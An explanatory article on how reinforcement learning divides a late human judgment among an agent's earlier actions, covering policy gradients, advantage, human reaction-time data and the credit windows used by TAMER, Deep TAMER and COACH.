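# Crediting delayed human judgments to the right actions in long agent trajectories

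## The problem: one late judgment and many possible causes

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it act and then making the actions that led to good results more likely. Often a person judges whether a result is good, and the judgment comes after the actions it concerns. Someone watching a robot might press a feedback button a second late, and someone reviewing finished software might not open it until the next morning. By then the system has taken many actions, and the training procedure has to determine which of them the judgment should make more or less likely.

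Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions".

### Agents, policies and trajectories

An agent is a program that acts in an environment and observes what happens. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose the next action, and in current systems that rule is a neural network. In each turn, an agent built on a language model writes a response or calls a tool, such as a command line, and receives the result. Its trajectory is the ordered record of everything it saw and did in one attempt at a task.

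In an invented but ordinary example, a coding agent has to change the database address of a web service and works for 60 turns. At turn 12 it edits the wrong one of two similarly named configuration files, the one that only the tests read. The tests pass, and the agent carries on with the rest of the job. At turn 41 it starts the service for the first time, and the service fails to connect to the database. The agent spends its remaining turns on a workaround and submits the result, which a reviewer rejects the next day.

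*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes this kind of work formally. The agent cannot see the whole state of the computer, so it chooses each action based on the history $h_t$, which consists of the task description and all actions and outputs before turn $t$. Its policy gives each possible action $a_t$ a probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, where $\theta$ is the network's parameters. The only reward, $R(\tau)$, comes at the end of the trajectory $\tau$ and is 1 if the final code passes a set of tests and 0 if it does not.

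The algebra stays the same if $R$ is a person's approval instead of a test result, but the evidence does not carry over as easily. Golubev and colleagues could run their tests 50 times and discard every task whose tests gave inconsistent results, which nobody can do with a human reviewer.

### How a judgment changes the policy

Most training of this kind uses a policy gradient. After a trajectory of $T$ turns, the procedure adjusts the network like this:

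$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the direction in which to move the network's parameters to make action $a_t$ more likely in situation $h_t$. The step size $\alpha$ is a small constant. The remaining factor, $c_t$, is the action's credit, which is how much the procedure uses the judgment to make that action more or less likely. Positive credit pushes the action's log-probability up, negative credit pushes it down, and zero credit leaves it unchanged.

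Some numbers make the stakes clearer. Suppose that at turn 12 the policy picked the wrong file with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4, and that a single adjustable score for each file sets those probabilities. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a credit of −1, one update lowers the probability of the wrong file from 0.60 to about 0.50. That is what the reviewer would want. Now suppose that at turn 20 the agent ran the tests, a sensible thing to do, and that it had a 0.4 chance of skipping them. Give turn 20 the same credit of −1, and the probability of running the tests also drops from 0.60 to about 0.50. The arithmetic is identical in the two cases. Whether the update teaches something useful or does damage depends entirely on $c_t$. (In a real network the two turns also share most of their adjustable numbers, so a push on one spills over into the other.)

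Within each turn, a language model writes its action as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The log-probability of the action is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so credit for turn 12 applies to the agent's written reasoning and the syntax of its edit command as well as to the few tokens that named the wrong file.

### Credit and advantage

So what should $c_t$ be? The simplest choice is to copy the final judgment to every turn. The standard answer in theory is the advantage, which measures how much better an action will turn out, on average, than the policy's typical choice in the same situation:

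$$A(h_t, a_t) = Q(h_t, a_t) - V(h_t)$$

Here $Q$ is the expected final reward if the agent takes action $a_t$ and then follows its policy to the end, and $V$ is the expected final reward before it chooses an action. Suppose the agent edits the right file 40% of the time, and its work is approved 80% of the time after it edits the right file and 10% of the time after it edits the wrong one. Then $V = 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.38$. Editing the wrong file has an advantage of $0.10 - 0.38 = -0.28$, and editing the right file has an advantage of $+0.42$. At turn 20, the agent has already edited the wrong file. If the tests cannot detect the mistake, the chance of approval is 10% whether or not the agent runs them, so running them has an advantage of zero.

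If $c_t$ equals the advantage, the update moves the policy, on average, in the direction that raises its expected reward. A good action can still deserve no credit. In a small decision problem from Pignatelli and colleagues, the first move alone determines whether the agent wins. Every later move on a winning path is optimal but contributes nothing, because any alternative would have won too.

An action's advantage also depends on what the agent would do next. An agent that habitually rechecked its configuration files would lose less by editing the wrong one at turn 12, since it would probably notice the mistake by turn 15. Because the agent's habits change during training, the same mistake deserves different amounts of blame at different stages.

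Nobody observes $Q$ or $V$. One trajectory yields one outcome, and it doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had edited the other file. To measure the difference directly, we would restore the computer to its state just before turn 12, let the agent continue from there many times with each file, and compare the results. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, specifies that such a comparison must use the same restored state, the same policy afterwards and the same way of scoring the result. These replays take a lot of compute even when automatic tests score them, and a human judge would also have to review each one.

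### Cause, symptom and verdict

A careless procedure would confuse three events in the 60-turn example. The cause is the edit at turn 12, and replacing it would probably change the outcome. The symptom is the failed connection at turn 41, the first visible sign of trouble. The verdict is the rejection the next day, which doesn't include a turn number.

Penalizing the step where a fault appears is worse than failing to identify the step that caused it. Starting the service at turn 41 was one of the better things the agent did, because it exposed the fault. Negative credit for that step would train the agent to stop checking.

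Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the same distinction in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* when sorting failed attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues from GitHub. They labelled each failure by the earliest stage that went wrong, so that a failed test at the end would not hide an earlier error. With planning, tools and context management all switched on, their smallest model (30 billion parameters) failed on 374 issues, and in 56% of those runs the first error was looking in the wrong file. Their largest model (550 billion parameters) failed on 171 issues, and its first error was looking in the wrong file in 16% of them and writing the patch in 65%. Checking the work was the first stage to go wrong in only 2% of the smallest model's failures and 7% of the largest model's.

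So errors like the one at turn 12 are common, at least in weaker models. But a language model assigned the stages, and it could see which files the known correct solution changes, which a reviewer rarely can. Three people independently labelled a sample of 50 of these failures, and each agreed with the model on at least 87.5% of their share. Still, the labels identify only the stage of an error, which is much coarser than the turn.

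Turn 12 also may not have been a bad decision. Zhang separates decision errors, where the agent had enough information and chose badly, from information gaps, where it lacked information that no available action could have supplied. If the agent had already listed both configuration files, turn 12 was a decision error. If it had never looked for them, the better lesson may concern turn 10 or 11, when it could have searched and did not. If nothing in the project showed which file the service reads, the agent can learn nothing about that choice from the rejection.

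### Three ways for a judgment to be late

A person who watches an agent live and presses a button to approve or disapprove responds after a short delay. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) point out in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that this delay is always present, and that the feedback may refer to one moment or to a whole sequence of behaviour. The training procedure therefore has to determine which moment the person was reacting to. Someone watching the coding agent would probably object a second or two after the failed connection. A procedure that corrected perfectly for the delay would blame turn 41, which is still 29 turns away from the mistake.

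A reviewer who sees only finished work judges it minutes, hours or days after the actions that produced it. This delay matters much less than the number of actions. If the reviewer rejects the work after 60 turns, the rejection is as hard to interpret ten seconds later as it is days later, because the difficulty is finding which turn explains it. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and picking one turn out of 60 takes almost six bits.

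Outcome feedback is a single judgment of a trajectory's final result, while process feedback judges each step or turn separately. According to *AgentLens* (2026), a method for scoring how coding agents work, several widely used collections of coding trajectories filter or organise their records mainly by outcome.

Sometimes an action's consequences appear only after it has been judged. Suppose the reviewer had approved the workaround and the service had broken three weeks later. It would then be unclear whether the approval was right and whether anyone would go back and change it. No method of dividing credit among the actions can correct a wrong verdict. Pignatelli and colleagues discuss actions whose effects appear only in the distant future, but in their setting the reward comes after the effects. Here the reviewer gives approval before the effects appear, so the agent may already have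 trained on it by the time the service breaks.

### How long the trajectories are

Sixty turns is not an extreme case. Zhang puts agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns and gives these typical ranges, with a school mathematics problem for comparison:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Simulated household tasks and shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
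| Tasks on realistic websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Software issues (SWE-bench) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
| Tasks on a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Zhang also mentions one software setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The survey credits that figure to *RAGEN* (2025), by Wang, Wang and colleagues, but *RAGEN* used four small environments and cut episodes off after five turns, so the figure must come from elsewhere. It is still plausible, because Fan and colleagues measured median lengths on SWE-bench Verified of 39 to 42 turns for their smallest model and 70 to 74 for their largest, each with a 128,000-token context window. Two years earlier, *SWE-agent* (2024), an early coding agent, averaged only 14.71 turns with GPT-4 on the issues it solved.

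A single final judgment is less useful on longer tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found that, in both training and evaluation, signals based only on the outcome become less informative as the number of required steps grows. More frequent comments help but don't remove the problem. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark in which a user steers a coding agent with messages as it works, sessions averaged about seven user messages. One of the longest had 27 messages and more than 1,000 agent steps, an average of more than 37 steps per message.

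## When people react to what an agent does

The reaction delay is the time a person watching an agent live takes to notice something, judge it, and then press a key or pull a face. This delay varies a lot, and some feedback arrives before the event it concerns, so a training procedure can't reliably find the moment the person meant by subtracting a fixed delay from the time of each key press.

### Response times in the laboratory

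Psychologists have timed simple responses since the nineteenth century. When one person answers the same kind of question hundreds of times, almost no answers come in the first fraction of a second, most come soon after that, and a few come much later. *Moving Beyond the Mean in Studies of Mental Chronometry*, a review of this work, describes the distributions of response times as almost always positively skewed, meaning the long tail is on the slow side. The average can be misleading because a few slow answers pull it above the typical response time.

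A common description treats each response time $D$ as the sum of two random parts:

$$D = G + E$$

$G$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $E$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $\tau$, so the average response time is $\mu + \tau$. Raising $\mu$ shifts the whole distribution of response times later, while raising $\tau$ stretches the tail and leaves the earliest responses roughly where they were.

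William Hockley used these quantities in 1984 to compare two search tasks. In one, people looked for a target among items on a screen. In the other, they decided whether an item belonged to a set they had memorised. Adding items slowed people in both tasks, but much of the slowing came from $\mu$ in the visual task and from $\tau$ in the memory task. Knox and Stone (2009) reprinted a page of these results in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, which introduced TAMER, an early method for training an agent with a person's approval and disapproval.

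The distinction matters for credit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an easy task has $\mu = 0.35$ seconds, $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.2$. The average response takes 0.55 seconds, and about 4% take longer than a second. Now make the task harder, so that the average rises to 0.75 seconds. If the increase is all in $\mu$, 11% of responses take longer than a second and about 1% take longer than a second and a half. If it is all in $\tau$, 20% and 6% do. The training procedure only has to look a little further back in the first case, but in the second it has to cover a longer stretch of actions, with less certainty about any one of them.

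People in these experiments know roughly when the item will appear and exactly what question they must answer. Someone watching a robot knows neither, so laboratory reaction times are probably closer to a lower limit than to a typical value.

### Labelling every move

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, ran a test much closer to agent training. Online workers watched a program move through a maze and pressed one key for each correct move and another for each wrong one. The program moved correctly 80% of the time, at one of three speeds. The researchers collected 281 responses and then excluded people who had labelled fewer than half of the moves, which removed 25% of them at the slowest speed and 43% at the fastest. The remaining workers performed as follows:

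| Time between moves | Correct moves labelled correctly | Wrong moves labelled correctly | Average delay, correct moves | Average delay, wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 74.1% | 53.4% | 364 ms | 539 ms |
| 1.0 s | 69.8% | 52.6% | 290 ms | 451 ms |
| 0.5 s | 56.4% | 21.6% | 177 ms | 203 ms |

At the slowest speed, people took 175 milliseconds longer to respond to a wrong move than to a correct one. Spotting a mistake may take more thought, or people may have kept a finger ready on the key for correct moves because wrong moves were rarer. Whatever the reason, subtracting one fixed delay from every response time would misplace praise and criticism by different amounts.

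The delays at the fastest speed seem too short, because it is hard to see a move, judge it and choose between two keys in 177 milliseconds. The study probably timed each press from the latest move, so a press made 677 milliseconds after one move would be recorded as a 177-millisecond response to the next. That would also help explain why accuracy on wrong moves fell so sharply, since a press meant to mark a move as wrong would usually be assigned to a correct move if it came one move late.

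Most of the workers said they would need between 1.5 and 3 seconds per move, or longer, to label everything correctly. This is a stated preference about pace, not a measured delay, but it fits the other results. Comfort ratings fell from 5.4 out of 7 at the slowest speed to 3.9 at the fastest, and even at the slowest speed only 40% of people thought they had marked every move correctly. Knox and Stone had similarly concluded from experience that several seconds between actions is enough for a trainer to label each one, and that several actions per second is too fast.

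The study mainly examined a faster signal than key presses. Five other volunteers wore electroencephalography (EEG) caps while they watched a program act every 1.5 seconds, and software searched the recordings for error-related potentials, the brain's electrical response to noticing a mistake. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) places the signal's negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and its positive peak 200 to 500 milliseconds after it. Much of the signal therefore occurs before the average key press in the maze. This narrow timing makes it easier to tell which move the person was reacting to, but the person has to wear the cap, and the software makes mistakes.

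### What faces give away

People also react without meaning to teach anything. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed 17 people, mostly computer science students, as they watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid for *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock or $5 for hitting a parked car. The watchers' pay rose and fell with its earnings. The researchers said they were recording reactions only for research.

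Two authors then marked when seven gestures began and ended in the videos, without seeing the game. Reactions were likely from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. Frowns tended to go with losses and nods with gains. These gestures typically began about 1.5 seconds after the event, roughly three times the delay of the key presses in the maze. Smiles were common but were a poor guide to whether the event was good or bad. Single gestures also did not clearly distinguish a $1 loss from a $5 loss.

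People's facial expressions are easier to interpret when they know an agent will learn from them. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) had museum visitors use key presses to train the main character of a Mario video game, and told some of them that the agent would also learn from their expressions. Using two seconds of video around each press, a model could tell positive presses from negative ones 70% of the time for visitors who were told this and 66% for those who weren't, compared with about 50% for guessing. When visitors could also see how their agents ranked against those of relatives and friends in the room, accuracy was 78% for those who were told and 73% for those who weren't.

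Reactions before an event are harder to interpret. People could often see a crash coming, because the taxi usually chose an object and drove straight towards it. But the best model that Cui and colleagues found for predicting the event from the face used only video from the event onwards. This is weak evidence that the earlier reactions were uninformative, because they chose the time window by random search on a small data set.

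They also tried to predict more than the event itself, including the advantage of each action and whether it was the best one available. None of these models did better on new data than a constant guess at the average. The researchers suspect a timing problem, because a face looks almost the same at two neighbouring time steps while the correct labels can be quite different. A frown could therefore help to detect that the taxi had hit something, but not to identify which turn had led to the collision.

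People may also react to something larger than a single action. In a second task, 14 of the same people watched a robot arm sort objects for recycling. Its motors received a new command every 25 milliseconds, but the researchers suspected that people were reacting to whole movements, such as picking up a can and dropping it in the bin, so they averaged the facial signal over each episode of up to 20 seconds. The resulting ranking of eight episodes agreed fairly well with the true one (a rank correlation of 0.70), but averaging discarded any information about timing within the episode.

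### Feedback about things that have not happened yet

A trainer who can see what an agent is about to do may react before it finishes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Trainers could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and +1 at any time, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback and stated that trainers could not tell Sophie what to do.

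Many trainers tried to use rewards to guide Sophie's next action anyway. For eight of the 18, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object that Sophie had last used. The researchers also looked at rewards for the empty bowl or empty baking tray while it was still on the shelf in front of Sophie. Leaving them there is never part of baking a cake, so a trainer who rewarded one must have meant "pick this up next". Fifteen of the 18 trainers gave such rewards. Being able to click on objects probably encouraged this, and a plain pair of buttons might produce less of it.

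The learning algorithm could not represent any of this, and treated every reward as feedback on what had just happened. If Sophie had just put down the spoon and the trainer clicked approvingly on the bowl, the algorithm strengthened putting down the spoon. Looking further back would not have helped, because the reward was for an action Sophie had not taken yet.

People also look ahead when they physically correct a robot. According to *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), they take hold of the robot when they believe it is failing or will fail. Their timing depends on a prediction, which depends on what they think of the robot.

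### Why the delay varies

How competent people think a robot is affects how soon they correct it. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) reports that people corrected the more competent robot sooner, by about 8% when its movements made its goal clear early on and about 6% when it moved in the way people would expect. They also stepped in while its path was still closer to the correct one. Perhaps small errors stand out more in a robot that usually does well. The delay changes as the agent improves, so a delay measured at the start of training may be wrong by the end.

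The difficulty of the judgment matters far more. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), people judging model-written responses took an average of 73 seconds for Reddit discussions and 51 seconds for chats. The medians were lower, around 52 and 34 seconds, so these times also have a slow tail. They include reading the context and answering a comprehension check, so they are a poor guide to how long the judgment itself took. But someone watching a language-model agent also has to read, and the agent may keep acting in the meantime.

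Attention is harder to measure. Participants in the taxi study sat in an isolated room with one thing to watch, but Cui and colleagues point out that observers are often busy with their own tasks. A system would therefore first have to work out whether a frown was a reaction to the agent.

Small studies can barely detect differences between people. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 people without prior training for *GUIDE* and noted that most earlier studies of this kind had fewer than ten participants, often including the system's designers. Each person guided agents in three games: bowling, finding treasure in a maze, and hide-and-seek. They gave feedback continuously for ten minutes by moving the mouse up and down a scale, without pressing any buttons.

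Before training began, everyone took six short cognitive tests, including one that measured how quickly they clicked when the screen changed colour. The 15 people with the highest overall scores trained better agents than the group as a whole, and the tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes best predicted agent performance. The paper prints an impossible value for the overall correlation, so the strength of the relationship is unclear. People with quicker reflexes tended to train better hide-and-seek agents. The authors suggest that in a fast game, a quick trainer's feedback matches the right actions more closely.

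Oddly, then, GUIDE used the same delay for everyone, shifting all feedback back by two seconds in bowling and one second in the other two games. The authors chose these values after trying the games themselves. If a trainer's true delay in hide-and-seek was 1.5 seconds, every judgment would have been credited to a moment half a second after the right one. The study did not measure how long each person took to give feedback, so it can't show how often this happened or how much harm it did.

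Still, in the two maze games the system's agents reached success rates up to 30% higher than agents that used the same learning algorithm without human feedback. The continuous scale probably made the fixed delay less harmful. If a trainer holds the mouse at "good" for three seconds and the correction is wrong by half a second, most of the feedback still lines up with the right behaviour. With a single key press, the same error could credit the wrong behaviour.

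### How feedback thins out

Li and colleagues' museum study is the largest source on how feedback changes over a session. Its 561 participants, aged 6 to 72, could each train an agent for up to 15 minutes, and the researchers kept 498 of them for analysis. In all four versions of the experiment, the number of time steps with feedback rose at first and then fell sharply. Li and colleagues cite earlier TAMER studies that found the same pattern.

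Sophie's trainers, by contrast, gave more rewards per action over the first three quarters of the session, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to decline. By the third quarter, many trainers were giving about one reward for every action. In interviews, trainers said that they gave more rewards once they realised their feedback was helping. Its effect could take a while to notice because Sophie tended to improve in jumps after a restart. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but feedback clearly does not always decline. People may keep giving feedback while they see it making a difference, and stop when the agent seems good enough or when they get tired.

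Silence from a trainer is ambiguous. Knox and Stone explain that the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may have left, satisfied with the result, so TAMER does not update its model when there is no feedback. An agent could provoke more feedback by behaving badly. Li and colleagues describe an experiment that deliberately made the agent worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down. Trainers responded with more feedback, but the agents ended up performing worse. To keep feedback coming, GUIDE trains a second network to imitate the person's feedback, and that network takes over after the first ten minutes. If the assumed feedback delay is wrong, the second network reproduces the error because it learns from the same misaligned examples.

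### What a delay model has to allow for

Let $d$ be the time of the feedback minus the time of the event it concerns. For a particular person $i$ on a particular task, a realistic distribution of $d$ has two parts:

$$f_i(d) = (1 - p_i)\, r_i(d) + p_i\, g_i(d)$$

Here $r_i$ describes reactions to past events, and $g_i$ describes feedback about future events, for which $d$ is negative. The share of this person's feedback that is about the future is $p_i$.

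The reaction part $r_i$ should be zero below some minimum delay, since nobody can see, judge and respond instantly. For example, an action that began a twentieth of a second before a key press did not cause it. Beyond the minimum, $r_i$ should rise quickly and then fall slowly. Where to cut off the tail depends on the task. When Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with Deep TAMER, an older algorithm, they let Deep TAMER's credit window reach back 4 seconds in bowling but only 1 second in the maze games.

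The subscript $i$ is there because one curve will not fit everyone. A reflex test at the start of a session would be an easy way to adjust the curve for each person, but it would mostly measure their minimum delay. Much of the variation comes from the time people need to decide. To measure that, a researcher would have to stage events at known times in the actual task and record when each person responds.

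Feedback about future actions is the hardest to credit. A procedure that only looks backwards effectively sets $p_i$ to zero and credits all guidance to the wrong actions. A press looks the same whether it refers to the past or the future, even if the procedure waits a few seconds to see what the agent does next. Giving trainers a separate way to offer guidance is more promising. Li and colleagues report that when Thomaz and Breazeal let people advise actions as well as reward them, the agent performed better.

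## Spreading a reaction over recent actions

Because reaction delays vary, a live-training algorithm can only estimate how likely each recent action is to be the one the trainer meant. It then divides the feedback among those actions in proportion to that likelihood. The period it considers is called the credit window. If the window is too short, it can miss the right action, and if it is too long, the right action gets hardly any of the credit.

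### TAMER's credit rule

TAMER trains a reward model, $\hat{H}(s, a)$, to predict the feedback a person would give to action $a$ in situation $s$. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It does not plan ahead, which makes sense only if trainers consider an action's later consequences when they judge it.

If the agent acts slowly enough, each press can go to the latest action. For faster tasks, Knox and Stone divide the press among several actions. They assume that each press concerns exactly one earlier action. They expect this assumption to be wrong sometimes, but they think the harm will be small because neighbouring actions get some of the credit anyway. They then choose a probability density $f(x)$ for a reaction delay of $x$ seconds and set it to zero below 0.2 seconds, their minimum reaction time.

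Now count the agent's steps backwards from the press, so that step 1 is the latest. Suppose step $i$ began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it. Its share of the credit is the probability that the delay falls within that interval:

$$w_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

The shares add up to 1. To save work, the algorithm forgets steps so old that their share is close to zero.

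Knox and Stone used this rule in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car sits between two steep hills and has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed to climb out. The car took a new action about every 150 milliseconds. They made all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds equally likely, so $f(x)$ is 2.5 per second inside that range and zero outside it. If the press arrives just as a step ends, the shares are:

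| Step, counting back | Seconds before the press | Overlap with the window | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–0.15 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15–0.30 | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30–0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

Earlier steps get no credit. If a press arrives halfway through a step, its credit spreads a little further, and the five latest steps get shares of 0, 0.0625, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.1875.

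Suppose the trainer takes 1.5 seconds to react, as people's faces typically did in the taxi study. The action they meant is about ten steps back, but the window ends at step 4. The three steps that share the credit happened roughly a second after the right one, when the car may already have been rolling the other way. The press still has its full effect on the model, but only through the wrong actions. The shares add up to 1 whether or not the right action is among them, so the calculation doesn't reveal the mistake.

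### Fitting the blend or fitting each action

The shares don't yet determine what the model learns. In TAMER, the model's predictions for the whole window form a weighted average, and the algorithm compares that average with the feedback $h$:

$$\text{error} = h - \sum_i w_i \, \hat{H}(s_i, a_i)$$

It then adjusts the model to shrink this one error, changing it most for the actions with the largest shares.

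Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced TAMER's simple linear model with a neural network that could learn from images of a game screen. They also changed what the model has to fit. Deep TAMER minimises a separate error for each action in the window:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_i w_i \left[\hat{H}(s_i, a_i) - h\right]^2$$

Each prediction now moves towards $h$ by itself, whatever the others are.

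Suppose a trainer presses −1 and two actions share the press equally. The model already predicts +1 for one action, from earlier praise, and 0 for the other, which is new. Under TAMER's rule, the blended prediction is 0.5, which is 1.5 too high. If each prediction can change independently and the algorithm repeats the update until the error is gone, both predictions fall by 1.5, to −0.5 and −1.5, and the action with the better record keeps the higher prediction. Under Deep TAMER's rule, both predictions end at −1, so the model no longer distinguishes between the actions.

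The same thing happens over many presses. Suppose good actions deserve +1 and bad ones −1, both are equally common and come in random order, and the trainer reacts to one of the two actions in the window at random. Two good actions then get +1, two bad ones get −1, and a mixed pair gets 0 on average. TAMER's rule can fit these averages exactly by predicting +1 for good actions and −1 for bad ones. Deep TAMER's predictions settle at +0.5 and −0.5, because half of the labels on each action are about its neighbour.

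That shrinkage need not matter, since the agent only has to pick the best action and the order is still right. But when $n$ actions share each press, the gap between good and bad actions shrinks to $1/n$ of its true size, so a longer window requires many more presses to distinguish the gap from noise.

Deep TAMER's window was very long in this sense. Its game ran at about 20 frames a second with an action on each frame, and Warnell and colleagues treated all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds as equally likely. One press therefore applied to about 76 frames, each with a share of about 1.3%. In a real game, neighbouring frames look almost the same and often contain the same action, so the credit is diluted less than that share implies. Trainers also gave feedback about once every 25 frames, so each frame fell inside roughly three windows.

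TAMER's rule has weaknesses too. Its sharper credit assignment depends on an accurate delay density, and it can't separate two actions that always occur together. Its predictions can also be wrong for individual actions and still fit the feedback. If one action has a prediction of +3 and the other −5, the average is −1, so a press of −1 changes neither. Warnell and colleagues thought that fitting each action separately better reflected how people give feedback, which they took to be about individual actions. They presented this as a hypothesis, and they changed the network and the loss together, so their results don't settle it.

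Deep TAMER also reuses feedback. It stores every key press with the frames in its window, updates the network as soon as a new press arrives, and trains again on stored presses every 10 frames. This provides more training from a person who presses a key only every second or so. But if a press is credited to the wrong frames, the network keeps training on that error for the rest of the session.

### A fixed delay and a fading trace

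In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues described real-time COACH, an algorithm that uses feedback to change the policy directly instead of through a reward model. It does this with a running record of recent actions called an eligibility trace, an idea from reinforcement learning research of the early 1980s.

At each step the algorithm fades the trace slightly and adds the direction that would make one action more likely. It adds the action from $d$ steps ago, to allow for the trainer's reaction time:

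$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d})$$

When feedback $f$ arrives, it moves the policy along the whole trace:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

The decay rate $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. An action that entered the trace $k$ steps ago has a weight of $\lambda^k$, so praise strengthens recent actions more than older ones.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They expected people to react in 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. They set $d = 6$, a delay of 0.198 seconds, to roughly match the fastest reactions, and the trace covered slower ones. For ordinary feedback of +1 or −1 they used $\lambda = 0.95$, which halves an action's weight about every 0.45 seconds. An action 1.5 seconds before the press still had about 13% of the weight of the newest one in the trace, whereas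 TAMER's Mountain Car window would have given it no weight.

A trace is convenient because the computer only has to keep one running total for each adjustable number in the policy, not the actions themselves. But the totals don't show how much each action contributed, so the computer can't later divide the credit from an old press differently.

The trainer could also give a reward of +4, which used a second trace with $\lambda = 0.9999$. In this trace, an action from a minute earlier keeps 83% of its weight, so a +4 reward reinforces almost everything the robot has been doing. TAMER's shares always add up to 1, but a trace's weights can add up to as much as 20 with $\lambda = 0.95$ and 10,000 with $\lambda = 0.9999$, so a reward spread over a longer trace can also have a larger total effect.

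The trainer used the +4 reward for what animal trainers call luring. She or he first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then pressed +4. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. It learned this and four other behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER, with its window set to 0.2–0.8 seconds, couldn't reinforce a long run of actions, so it failed at the lure task, as MacGlashan and colleagues had expected.

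Spreading praise almost evenly over a long stretch worked here because the trainer had arranged for that stretch to be good. Turning towards the cylinder, driving to it and stopping were all worth repeating. If the robot had done something wrong halfway, the same press would have reinforced that too. The only trainer was also one of the paper's authors, who knew how both traces worked and when to use each. An untrained person might easily press +4 after a stretch that was only partly good.

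### Results with human trainers

Knox and Stone got their best-known result, in Tetris, without a credit window. They counted the final placement of each piece as one action, so the agent acted less than once a second and trainers could judge each placement separately. Nine people trained agents, each after two practice runs. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The best comparable learning method that Knox and Stone found in earlier work cleared about 5 lines by its third game and took 120 games to reach 50. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think the agent could get any better.

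The Mountain Car experiment did use the window. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, with the first agent as practice. Knox and Stone compared these agents with Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns from the task's own score. They tuned one version to do well over 3 episodes and another over 20. On average, the human-trained agents consistently beat the 3-episode version. They also beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, then roughly matched it. Agents trained by the five best trainers stayed ahead of both versions throughout, while those trained by the five worst were somewhat behind the 20-episode version.

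These results show that people can train an agent quickly while it acts six or seven times a second. They are weaker evidence that the window helped, because Knox and Stone didn't run Mountain Car with a different window or with none. We can't tell how many presses were credited to the right action, or whether the worst trainers were slow to react, poor judges of the driving, or both.

In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), Knox, Stone and Breazeal changed a physical robot's actions to suit the credit window. They taught the robot, Nexi, to move in relation to an object the trainer carried. Nexi could turn left, turn right, drive forward or stay still. Each turn lasted 2.5 seconds and each of the other actions 1.5 seconds, and the credit window covered 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the press. If presses arrive at random moments, the entire window lies inside a single action for about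 60% of presses with the 1.5-second actions and about 76% with the turns. The remaining presses divide their credit between two neighbouring actions.

They made the actions this long because of a timing problem that simulations rarely have. The robot needed time to speed up, so when it switched to a new action, the trainer saw the change after the computer recorded it. During that gap, a trainer could praise the old action while the algorithm credited the new one. To reduce such switches early in training, Nexi repeated its previous action whenever several actions had the same predicted feedback.

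Nexi learned all five behaviours the trainer tried to teach it, although some earlier sessions failed. Nearly all the failures happened because the trainer was mistaken about what the robot was doing or sensing. Most often, the object moved out of range of the tracking cameras and the trainer didn't notice that the robot had lost it, a problem unrelated to reaction time. Knox and colleagues fixed this with an audible alarm. The only trainer was the first author, so these results show what an expert can do.

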